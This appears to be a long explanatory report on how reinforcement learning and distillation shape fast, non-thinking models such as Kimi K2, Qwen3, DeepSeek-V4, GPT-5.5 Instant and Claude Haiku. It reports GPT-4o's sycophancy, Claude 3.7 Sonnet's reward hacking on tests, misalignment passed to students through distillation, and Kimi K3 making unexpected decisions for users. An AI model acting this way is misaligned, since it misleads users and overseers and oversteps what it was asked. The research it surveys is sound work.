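The probability of an answer should therefore rise by a definite factor if its reward is above average and fall by a definite factor if its reward is below average. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the correct answers had a credit of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. With an invented τ of 1, the formula moves the probability of a correct answer towards 1.65 times its old value and that of a wrong answer towards 0.61 times. A larger τ makes the updates smaller, so with τ at 5 the factors are about 1.11 and 0.90.

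To keep this process stable across so many kinds of task, the team kept training K2 to imitate a set of hand-picked examples during RL, so that it wouldn't forget what they had taught it or fit too closely to the RL tasks. The team also started with a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more varied, and lowered it as training went on, so that K2 could try many approaches early and settle on reliable ones later.

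### A budget instead of a price

RL often makes a model's answers longer, because extra working helps on hard problems. The Kimi Team judged that outside reasoning tasks the benefit often didn't justify the extra length, so it set a token limit for each type of task when training K2. The training software cut off and penalized any answer that went over its limit. According to the team, this made K2 use tokens much more efficiently. The team doesn't report the limits or the size of the penalty.

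A token budget discourages very long answers but, unlike a per-token penalty, doesn't encourage the model to cut corners on answers that already fit. In the invented example above, a budget of 500 tokens would cut off answer C, the complete program. A and B would both fit and keep their full scores of 0.6 and 0.9, so B would beat A no matter how severe the penalty for exceeding the budget.

It also means that K2's answers don't have to be short. In testing, the team allowed up to 8,192 output tokens on most benchmarks. K2 scored 49.5 on AIME 2025, about twice the 24.7 of Qwen3-235B with thinking off, probably by writing out much of its working in the answer itself. K2 has no separate reasoning phase, but its budget left room for reasoning on the types of task that needed it.

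### What K2's score on software repair can show

K2-Instruct's most noticed result was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in existing software and their repairs are tested. Working as an agent with a command line and a file editor, K2-Instruct solved 65.8% of the problems in a single attempt. DeepSeek-V3-0324, another open model without extended thinking, solved 38.8% under the same heading in the Kimi Team's comparison. K2-Instruct's score was strong for a non-thinking model in July 2025, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had 72.5%, and DeepSeek later reported 73.6% for V4-Pro in Non-think mode.

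The 27-point gap doesn't measure the effect of RL, because the two models differ in many other ways. K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but uses 13% fewer for each token. It has 384 expert subnetworks, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and half as many attention heads. Moonshot also pretrained K2 on its own data, including knowledge and mathematics texts rewritten by a language model, and then trained it on the large set of tool-use examples during SFT.

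Some of K2's advantage may already have been present in the base model. On EvalPlus, a set of programming tests, K2's base model scored 80.3 and DeepSeek-V3's scored 65.6. On LiveCodeBench, their scores were much closer, at 26.3 and 24.6.

There is some evidence that training on tools mattered. The Kimi Team also ran SWE-bench Verified in a simpler form where the model submits one patch without running tests. K2 scored 51.8% and DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 36.6%, a gap of 15 points. The gap nearly doubled when the models could act over many steps, which is the skill K2's tool-use training was meant to build. But K2 was trained on that skill in both SFT and RL, and these figures don't show how much each stage contributed. Scores from just before RL, like those Alibaba gives for Qwen3, would show this, but the comparison published for K2-Instruct includes only the finished model and other developers'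 models.

The scores of Ant Group's Ling-1T, a non-reasoning model of about the same size, can't isolate the effect of RL either, because the model saw so much worked reasoning in pretraining. Its RL works on sentences, while GRPO works on tokens and Alibaba's GSPO works on whole answers. Sentences are a plausible choice for a model that often reasons inside its answer, since one sentence will often contain one step.

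### RL at several effort levels in 2026

Moonshot changed the design after K2. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes K2's successor, which has both a thinking mode and an instant mode. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, has no instant mode. According to its model card, quoted by SemiAnalysis, K3 "always has thinking enabled", with a choice of low, high or max effort.

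K3 is therefore evidence about quick reasoning, not about answers with no reasoning. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights RL across general, agentic and coding tasks and at several effort levels. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an independent commentary, explains that Moonshot trained nine separate teachers, one for each combination of the three areas and three effort levels, and then distilled them into one model. So the low-effort setting has its own RL-trained teachers and is not just a model trained to think hard with its reasoning cut short.

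At launch, K3 ran at max effort by default, with the other two levels to follow. Moonshot warns in its launch post (Kimi, 2026) of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous or a small problem comes up. The company attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks. It doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT, or report whether the tendency is weaker at low effort.

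Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, took K3 as the starting point for its own coding model and trained all the effort levels together. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward for one attempt as

R = S − λₑ C,

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λₑ is the price of cost at effort level e. This is the same kind of trade-off as in the three-answer example, but with a different price at each level. Moonshot, by contrast, used a token budget in K3's RL that varied with the problem and the stage of training.

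Cognition matched each price to the slope of K3's curve of performance against cost at that effort level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one more unit of cost raises K3's chance of success by 10 percentage points at medium effort but by only 1 point at max. The matching prices are then 0.10 and 0.01. If an extra unit of cost at medium effort brings the usual 10 points, the penalty cancels the gain and the model's expected reward stays the same. The reward rises only if the model succeeds more often at the same cost, or equally often at a lower cost. This keeps RL from gradually making the medium setting behave like max.

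The effort levels behave differently in the finished model. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a coding benchmark, SWE-2 took an average of 53 steps per task at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max. At medium effort it made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps, compared with 48 for Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7. K3 already had several effort levels, so we can't attribute the whole difference between SWE-2's levels to Cognition's RL. Comparing SWE-2 with K3 is more informative, because SWE-2 started from K3's weights. The score on the same benchmark rose from 44.2% to 50.0%, and Cognition reports gains of 5 to 6 points on many others.

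Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, lets users set how much it thinks, down to no thinking at all. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced the model in July with "controllable thinking effort" and training on tasks that ranged from coding and tool use to factual accuracy. The company's documentation page *Thinking effort* defines the setting as a number from 0.0 up to, but not including, 1.0. The preset "none" is 0.0, "low" is 0.3 and the default, "high", is 0.9. A larger number generally encourages more reasoning but doesn't guarantee a longer response.

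The company released a second generation in November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits part of the improvement to "a large, unified RL run" and describes RL on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of these tasks, a grader model assessed both how Inkling approached the problem and whether its code passed the tests. Because every effort setting uses the same weights, this RL also shaped the model that answers at the lowest setting. However, the description of one unified run doesn't establish whether Thinking Machines rewarded answers written at that setting.

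## Does a cheap model that learned by copying escape reinforcement learning?

A developer can build a fast model by training it to match a larger one, without ever scoring its answers for correctness or appeal. This method, called distillation, is the best reason to think that some cheap models avoided RL. Alibaba made six of its eight Qwen3 models this way, including all the smallest ones.

### Six small models and their teachers

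*Qwen3 Technical Report* divides the distillation into two phases. In the off-policy phase, the student imitated answers its teachers had written in both thinking and non-thinking modes, which taught it basic reasoning and how to switch modes. In the on-policy phase, the student wrote its own answers in one mode or the other. At each position a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the 235B flagship, supplied its probabilities for the next token, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. The Qwen team mentions no verifier or reward model in either phase, but the teachers had already gone through two rounds of RL.

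The team also directly compared distillation with RL. It took one 8B model at the end of the off-policy phase and trained it further with each method separately, using only math and coding questions.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| After RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
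| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced better scores than reinforcement learning (RL) in a tenth of the computing time. That saving depends on already having a good teacher, and Alibaba had trained its teacher with RL earlier. The scores evidently come from thinking mode, since the finished 8B model gets only 29.1 on AIME 2024 without thinking. The table therefore doesn't show how the two methods compare for fast answers.

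The team also measured the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. RL didn't change that share on either the 2024 or the 2025 exam, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% and from 83.3% to 86.7%, respectively. The team takes this as a sign that a stronger teacher expands what the student can do, but each exam has 30 problems, so the gain is only one problem per exam.

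### DeepSeek-V4's last stage

DeepSeek used distillation for its largest model as well as its cheaper one. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the post-training largely follows that of an earlier model, V3.2, except that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed RL stage, in which a single model trains on many kinds of task together. The model that customers use therefore got its final training by copying specialist models that DeepSeek had trained with RL.

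The student's training makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ).

Here π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is one of the specialists and wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to that specialist. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For one question and one teacher it is

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ_y student(y) · log( student(y) / teacher(y) ),

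where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Put in words, the student writes answers, and the loss is the average gap between the log-probability that the student gave to each answer and the one that the teacher gives to it. The loss is zero when the two models agree completely. It is large when the student often writes things that the teacher would almost never write. Leaving out some of the teacher's rarer answers costs the student little.

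Engineers call this the *reverse* KL because it is averaged over the student's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers minimises the forward KL, which is averaged over the teacher's answers.

Developers can estimate the reverse KL with little compute by using only the probabilities of the token the student wrote at each position. The log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's becomes the credit for that token, replacing the credit GRPO would compute from rewards. Developers can therefore run distillation on ordinary RL software. DeepSeek found this estimate too noisy and the training often unstable, so at every position it compares the two models' probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

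### Why a copy inherits the effect of reward

RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the model that it started from, known as the reference. The aim is then to maximise

E[ r(y) ] − b · KL(model ‖ reference),

where r(y) is the reward for an answer, E is the average over the model's own answers and b is the strength of the penalty. The best possible model for this objective has a simple form:

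teacher(y) = reference(y) · exp( r(y)/b ) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. RL with a penalty thus starts from the reference's probabilities and raises those of the well-rewarded answers.

Now suppose that a student copies this ideal teacher. Taking logarithms gives

log teacher(y) = log reference(y) + r(y)/b − log Z.

Substituting that into the formula for the reverse KL gives

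KL(student ‖ teacher) = KL(student ‖ reference) − E[ r(y) ]/b + log Z,

and multiplying by −b and rearranging gives

E[ r(y) ] − b · KL(student ‖ reference) = b · log Z − b · KL(student ‖ teacher).

The left-hand side is the RL objective applied to the student. On the right, b · log Z doesn't depend on the student. So bringing the student closer to the teacher also raises its expected reward minus the penalty, even though the student's training uses no reward.

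In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The reference gives a frank answer with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.2. Human raters give the frank answer a reward of 0 and the flattering one a reward of 1, and b is 0.5. The frank answer keeps its weight of 0.8, while the flattering one gets 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. Dividing both by their sum, 2.28, produces a teacher that gives the frank answer with probability 0.35 and the flattering one with probability 0.65. The table shows four possible students.

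| Student's probability of flattering | Expected reward | 0.5 × KL to reference | Reward minus penalty | KL to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (same as the reference) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 (same as the teacher) | 0.65 | 0.24 | **0.41** | **0.00** |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A student model that matches its teacher also does best on the raters' objective. It gives flattering answers two times in three, even though its developer may never have employed a rater.

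Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning beyond Teacher* that on-policy distillation from any teacher is equivalent to RL with a KL penalty. The reward is log( teacher(y) / reference(y) ), and the reference can be any model. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise treats the version that scores only sampled tokens as optimising a reward derived from the teacher.

This generality weakens the argument against distilled models that they are "maximising a reward". The algebra also holds for a teacher that never received a reward, so a student that copied a pure predictor would be maximising a reward for resembling that predictor. That shouldn't bother anyone who wants a predictor. It does matter how the teacher came to differ from its reference, and in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, rewards for correct and well-liked answers produced a large part of that difference.

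A student can even take the effect of the reward further than its teachers did. *Learning beyond Teacher* multiplies the implied reward by a factor greater than 1. In the business-plan example, a factor of 1.5 would raise the probability of flattery from 0.65 to 0.83, just as RL with a weaker penalty would have. The paper tested the method on Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode, with teachers made by training the same model with RL in separate areas. The single student consistently outperformed all of its teachers on mathematics and coding.

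### Where the equivalence breaks down

No real teacher matches the ideal one in the derivation, because RL stops after a limited number of steps and samples only a few answers to each question. But the student still copies whatever its teacher learned from the rewards, including mistakes. RL has therefore shaped the student's behaviour, even though the student may not maximise the original reward.

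Some teachers are so far from ideal that copying them doesn't resemble RL. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with an ideal teacher, RL and distillation push a model in the same direction at the start of training. The paper also tests self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. The updates often pointed away from the direction that would raise reward on new problems. After 200 training steps on coding problems, Qwen3-8B scored 3.7 points higher on unseen problems with GRPO and 2.5 points lower with self-distillation. These teachers had no extra RL training, so the result isn't evidence against copying from specialists like DeepSeek's, but it does show that a distillation loss doesn't improve reward by itself.

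A student also gets corrections only on text it writes in response to its training prompts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the implied reward becomes unreliable when a student starts writing text to which both the teacher and the reference assign low probability. The ratio between those two tiny probabilities can be large but meaningless.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, measured how much of a teacher model's improvement from RL a student model gains through distillation. They pretrained a small model on synthetic mathematics problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then used RL to train one copy, the teacher, on problems that needed 11 to 14. They then distilled the teacher into another copy, the student, on the same kind of problem. The student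 gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17, which neither model had practised.

Their experiments with Qwen3-8B show that students also copy the harm RL does to their teachers. The team trained teachers with RL on three sets of mathematics problems and distilled each teacher into a student that started from the same model. On tests close to the training data, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the teachers scored 11.4 points lower on average than the model they started from, and the students scored 8.6 points lower. Some of the students' loss evidently came from training on narrow data rather than from the teachers, because a student of the stronger Qwen3-32B also lost 3.0 points on the hard problems.

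### Do traits pass along with skills?

For someone who wants a neutral adviser, a teacher's dispositions are more of a concern than its mathematics. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a disposition even from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without that prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Then they asked the student about its favourite animal.

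When the animal was a wolf and the student had Qwen's standard system prompt in both fine-tuning and testing, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, it reached 97.9%. The effect was fragile. When the researchers fine-tuned the student with the standard prompt but removed it for the test, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. It was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer to the student, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

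*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. The teacher's system prompt shifts its internal activity in one direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed that component from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction to a model's activity by hand had no effect, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. The mechanism also implies that preferences should transfer poorly between different models, because each model represents concepts differently. In the researchers' experiments, subliminal learning needed both LoRA and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the update size separately for each weight.

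Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute these conditions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They transmitted a preference to Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, while training all its weights with a plain optimiser, which needed a much higher learning rate. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students trained on numbers showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

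Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, which is closer to what Alibaba and DeepSeek do. They fine-tuned a teacher on documents in which people love bears most of all. The student continued ordinary passages of text, with mentions of bears screened out, and learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of the signal was fairly direct, since the teacher gave animal words more probability even where the text didn't mention animals. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer. Almost none remained when a 160-million-parameter Pythia model taught a 410-million-parameter one.

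These are simple preferences, mostly in small models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested more serious behavior. They fine-tuned teachers on harmful or untruthful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then used each teacher to train a student, a well-behaved copy of the original model, on harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of the test questions and the teachers to 83.3%. The students' results were as follows:

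| How the student learned | Misaligned answers after training on varied everyday prompts | Misaligned answers after training on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

In the on-policy case, the student trained on its own text, and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the tokens the student chose. Filtering out the student's misaligned answers before each update, which removed 15–20% of the samples, didn't reduce the transfer of misalignment. Training on mathematics problems transferred much less, even with six times as many examples per pass through the data. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines what kind of behaviour transfers and the data controls how much. Well-behaved teachers also brought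 misaligned students back to nearly their original state.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) shows subliminal learning on seven more tasks and proposes a way to detect and block an inherited trait without knowing in advance what it is. Developers may eventually be able to filter what a student inherits, but neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek describes such a filter in its technical report.

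In the experiments on preferences and misalignment, the teachers' traits came from prompts or fine-tuning, not from RL. Askin and colleagues cite a closer case from production training, in which models had learned to cheat on their rewards. Removing the cheating episodes from the data didn't remove the later misalignment. There is also little reason to expect a trait's origin to matter, because the student receives only the teacher's probabilities, which are the same whether imitation or reward produced them.

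Commercial distillation should transmit traits more easily than these experiments do, because the developer isn't trying to keep them out of the training data. If RLHF has made a teacher agreeable, a student that copies its replies to everyday questions learns to be agreeable from the replies themselves. Subliminal learning matters mainly for distillation on narrow or filtered data, where a developer might expect the traits not to transfer.

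### A model's own training and its ancestry

"Trained without RL" can therefore mean that a model had **no RL step in its own training**, which appears to be true of Qwen3-8B. It can also mean that the model had **no RL in its ancestry**, so that neither it nor any model whose answers or probabilities it learned from was trained with RL. Qwen3-8B doesn't meet this second definition, and neither does DeepSeek-V4 in any mode.

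It is reasonable to call a model like Qwen3-8B non-RL, because the name accurately describes how its developer trained it. The difference also matters in practice. A model in RL can find a new way to fool a grader and earn reward for it. A distilled student has no grader, so it can inherit its teacher's tricks, but training won't reward it for inventing others. Wang and colleagues also found that distillation changed the weights less than RL did, on average, and caused about a quarter less forgetting than RL had caused in the teachers.

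For most purposes, the stronger case is that a model trained by copying does not escape RL. The derivation shows that copying an RL-trained teacher can amount to pursuing the teacher's reward, and the experiments show that skills, damage and dispositions all pass to students in substantial amounts. When the distillation is on-policy, even the claim that the student had "no RL step" is debatable. The student writes an answer, another model scores each token, and training makes the high-scoring tokens more likely, which is close to the usual definition of RL. The claim fits better when the student only imitates a fixed set of its teacher's answers, though the teacher was still trained with RL.

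The right term depends on why someone is asking. An auditor looking for where a model could have learned to cheat needs to know about RL steps in that model's own training. Someone who wants forecasts from a model that never learned to favour pleasing answers needs to know how the models it copied were trained, and a chat model distilled from RL-trained teachers doesn't qualify.

It can be hard to tell how much a model has learned indirectly from RL. Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pretraining text, including textbooks and question-and-answer material. The Qwen team doesn't specify whether those were base models or versions that had been through RL. If they had been through RL, even the Qwen3 base models, which have had no post-training, learned partly from text written by models trained with RL.

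## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose about their fast models?

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models, and they describe the training stage by stage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their commercial chat models private, so outsiders have to infer how they were trained from announcements, developer documentation and system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. All three companies have described using reinforcement learning (RL) in models that can answer without thinking, though the clearest statements date from 2024 and 2025. Those statements make RL very likely in the fast products on sale in late 2026, but they don't describe how each product was made. The open-weight models show what a developer can do, but they don't establish how these three companies trained their own models.

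### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave its fullest account of RL in a chat model after a flawed update to GPT-4o, which had no thinking mode and was the model most people used in ChatGPT. The version released in late April 2025 was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it favored answers that pleased users even when those answers served them badly. A week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how OpenAI trains such models.

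OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, each with new post-training. In post-training, the company fine-tunes a pretrained base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs RL with several reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

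The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

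Changes that look harmless can add up, as in this invented example. Suppose a user wants to quit a job on impulse. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while an agreeable answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. One change gives user ratings 40% of the total weight. Another makes the primary signal slightly more lenient, raising the agreeable answer's score on it to 0.55.

| Changes made | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the agreeable answer |
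|---|---|---|
| None | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| User ratings added | **0.68** | 0.66 |
| Primary signal more lenient | **0.80** | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.68 | **0.69** |

The frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but with both changes RL starts to favour the agreeable one. OpenAI doesn't identify its primary signal, give the real weights, or separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. Its account therefore supports the claim that the reward mix caused the problem more than the popular claim that the thumbs-up button alone caused it.

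Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence.

OpenAI had tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update. The user trial was a weak safeguard here because it measured approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been added to the reward.

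OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

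The episode is direct evidence that a company can train a chat model heavily on reward without teaching it to reason before it answers. OpenAI scored GPT-4o's ordinary replies, and the model's later replies showed the resulting habits.

### GPT-5 and the last Instant model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models. The GPT-5 system card lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to the reasoning model o3. In the training section, OpenAI explains that its reasoning models, including gpt-5-thinking and two smaller versions, learned to reason through RL. That list doesn't include gpt-5-main, so a reader could easily conclude that the fast model was trained without RL.

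But the sentence is about learning to reason. In the card's discussion of sycophancy, OpenAI says it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when it post-trained the GPT-5 models. It then tested gpt-5-main, which scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that gpt-5-main received this reward, but the passage strongly implies it.

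GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, was the last fast model that OpenAI sold under the "Instant" name. The training section of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes where the data came from and how OpenAI filtered it, but doesn't mention RL. Two months earlier, in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had repeated that its reasoning models learn to reason through RL. OpenAI had also named RLHF in its card for GPT-4.5, a chat model, so it doesn't always leave RL out of the cards for such models.

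According to the Instant card, OpenAI deployed GPT-5.5 Instant at a low reasoning effort but tested its abilities at "xhigh", a far higher setting. The model could therefore reason at length, a skill that OpenAI generally attributes to RL in its reasoning models. This is a good reason to think that GPT-5.5 Instant went through RL too. It may instead have learned to reason by distillation from a teacher model, in which case the teacher was probably trained with RL.

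OpenAI probably trained GPT-5.5 Instant separately from GPT-5.5 Thinking at some stage, rather than just turning down Thinking's effort. Even at xhigh effort, Instant did worse than Thinking on cybersecurity tests, and it was especially poor at long tasks. Two copies of the same weights shouldn't differ that much at high effort. OpenAI doesn't explain in the training section what it did differently for Instant.

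OpenAI writes in the card that it ran its safety tests "on the base model, without system-level safeguards". Here "base model" evidently means the finished model without the outside filters that ChatGPT adds, though readers could mistake it for a model straight from pretraining. OpenAI dropped the word "base" in its next card.

OpenAI also kept changing GPT-5.5 Instant after launch. On a set of difficult prompts about sexual content, where 1 is a perfect safety score, the original version scored 0.836 and the May update 0.989. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the May update scored 0.852 and the June update 0.967. Changes of that size suggest further training, but the scores don't show whether OpenAI used RL, more examples to imitate, or both.

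### Instant becomes a setting

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with two models from its GPT-5.6 family. Free and Go users got Luna, the smaller model, while Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, with a slider for reasoning effort. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives "instant" as an example of the lowest reasoning settings, so the word no longer refers to a separate model. In July, OpenAI had already begun to report GPT-5.6's results as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score.

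OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those settings account for the vast majority of use. So most ChatGPT answers come from a model that can reason but reasons little or not at all. The training section of the August card again describes the data and doesn't mention RL.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Sol took over for paying users on 7 October and GPT-6 Luna began reaching Free and Go users the next day, with settings from Instant to Extra High. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reports that in late November OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation.

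The best evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna with RL comes from combining several statements. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that both were trained "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", OpenAI's larger model. *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment, and its system card mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning". If Sol and Luna's training was similar, it included RL.

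However, OpenAI made the remark about similar methods in September, when it released the versions of Sol and Luna for its Work and Codex products. The chat versions are separate models with their own safety card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and OpenAI could have built them differently. The cheapest way to make a chat version is to give an existing model more post-training, which would leave the earlier RL in place, and OpenAI's practice with GPT-4o suggests that tuning for conversation involves more RL. The inference that the chat versions were trained with RL is therefore strong, although it rests on how the company usually works.

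The Instant setting also may not switch reasoning off. According to the software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Sol* (TrustList, 2026), OpenAI's programming interface (API) rejects a reasoning effort of "none" for this model. If the chat version works the same way, GPT-6.2 Sol does a small amount of reasoning before an Instant answer.

### Anthropic's switch

Anthropic trained fast models with RL before it offered a thinking mode. Its 2024 model card for Claude 3 describes Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles to guide the model during RL. The Claude 3 family included Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, and none of the models in the family had a thinking mode.

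Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, introduced a thinking mode that could be turned on or off, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. Developers could limit how many tokens the model spent on it. Anthropic stated that turning the mode on gave the same model more time to work on a question, rather than switching to a different model.

Anthropic says in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model learned extended thinking through RL. It also reports that in coding tasks, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the values the tests expected without solving the general problem. Anthropic traced this to reward hacking during RL, where a model finds a way to earn reward without doing what its developer wanted. The model used the same weights with extended thinking on or off, so RL had also changed the weights behind its fast answers. However, the card's account of extended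 thinking doesn't establish that Anthropic scored answers written without it during RL.

Finer control has gradually replaced the switch. With Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model determines when and how long to think, guided by an effort setting. In late 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest line, still allows thinking to be turned off at most effort levels, unlike Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

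Haiku 5.5 with thinking off is therefore the closest to a non-thinking product among these current Claude models. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the setting changes how a single model responds, so any RL that taught Haiku 5.5 to think will also have altered the weights it uses to answer without thinking. Anthropic's earlier cards make such RL very likely, but they can't show what mix of RL, imitation and distillation went into a model released much later.

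### Google's Flash and Flash-Lite

Google has made it harder to turn off thinking in its Flash models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in April 2025, let developers set a budget of thinking tokens, which could be zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, didn't think unless a developer turned thinking on. Gemini 3 Flash replaced the budget with named levels, and the lowest, "minimal", doesn't guarantee that the model won't think. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash don't accept even that level, so these versions are fast and fairly cheap reasoning models.

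Google's 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family says post-training included supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and RL. Google had increased the share of computing power that went to RL. Some rewards came from checkable results and others from models that graded the output. The thinking models learned through RL to use extra computation before answering.

The same report says that Google trained models of Flash size and smaller partly by distillation from a larger teacher model. To save space, Google stored only some of the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. An earlier report named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

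Google's description is consistent with a teacher that had already been trained with RL or one fresh from pretraining. If the teacher was fresh from pretraining, the student would have learned to copy another predictor and would have been trained on reward only later, in its own post-training. In both cases, a Flash model that then went through the family's RL stage was not trained only to predict text.

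### The statements compared

The last column of this table lists what the statements in the second column leave unclear. These gaps are not evidence that a company trained its fast models without RL.

| Product | Stated about RL | What can be inferred | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
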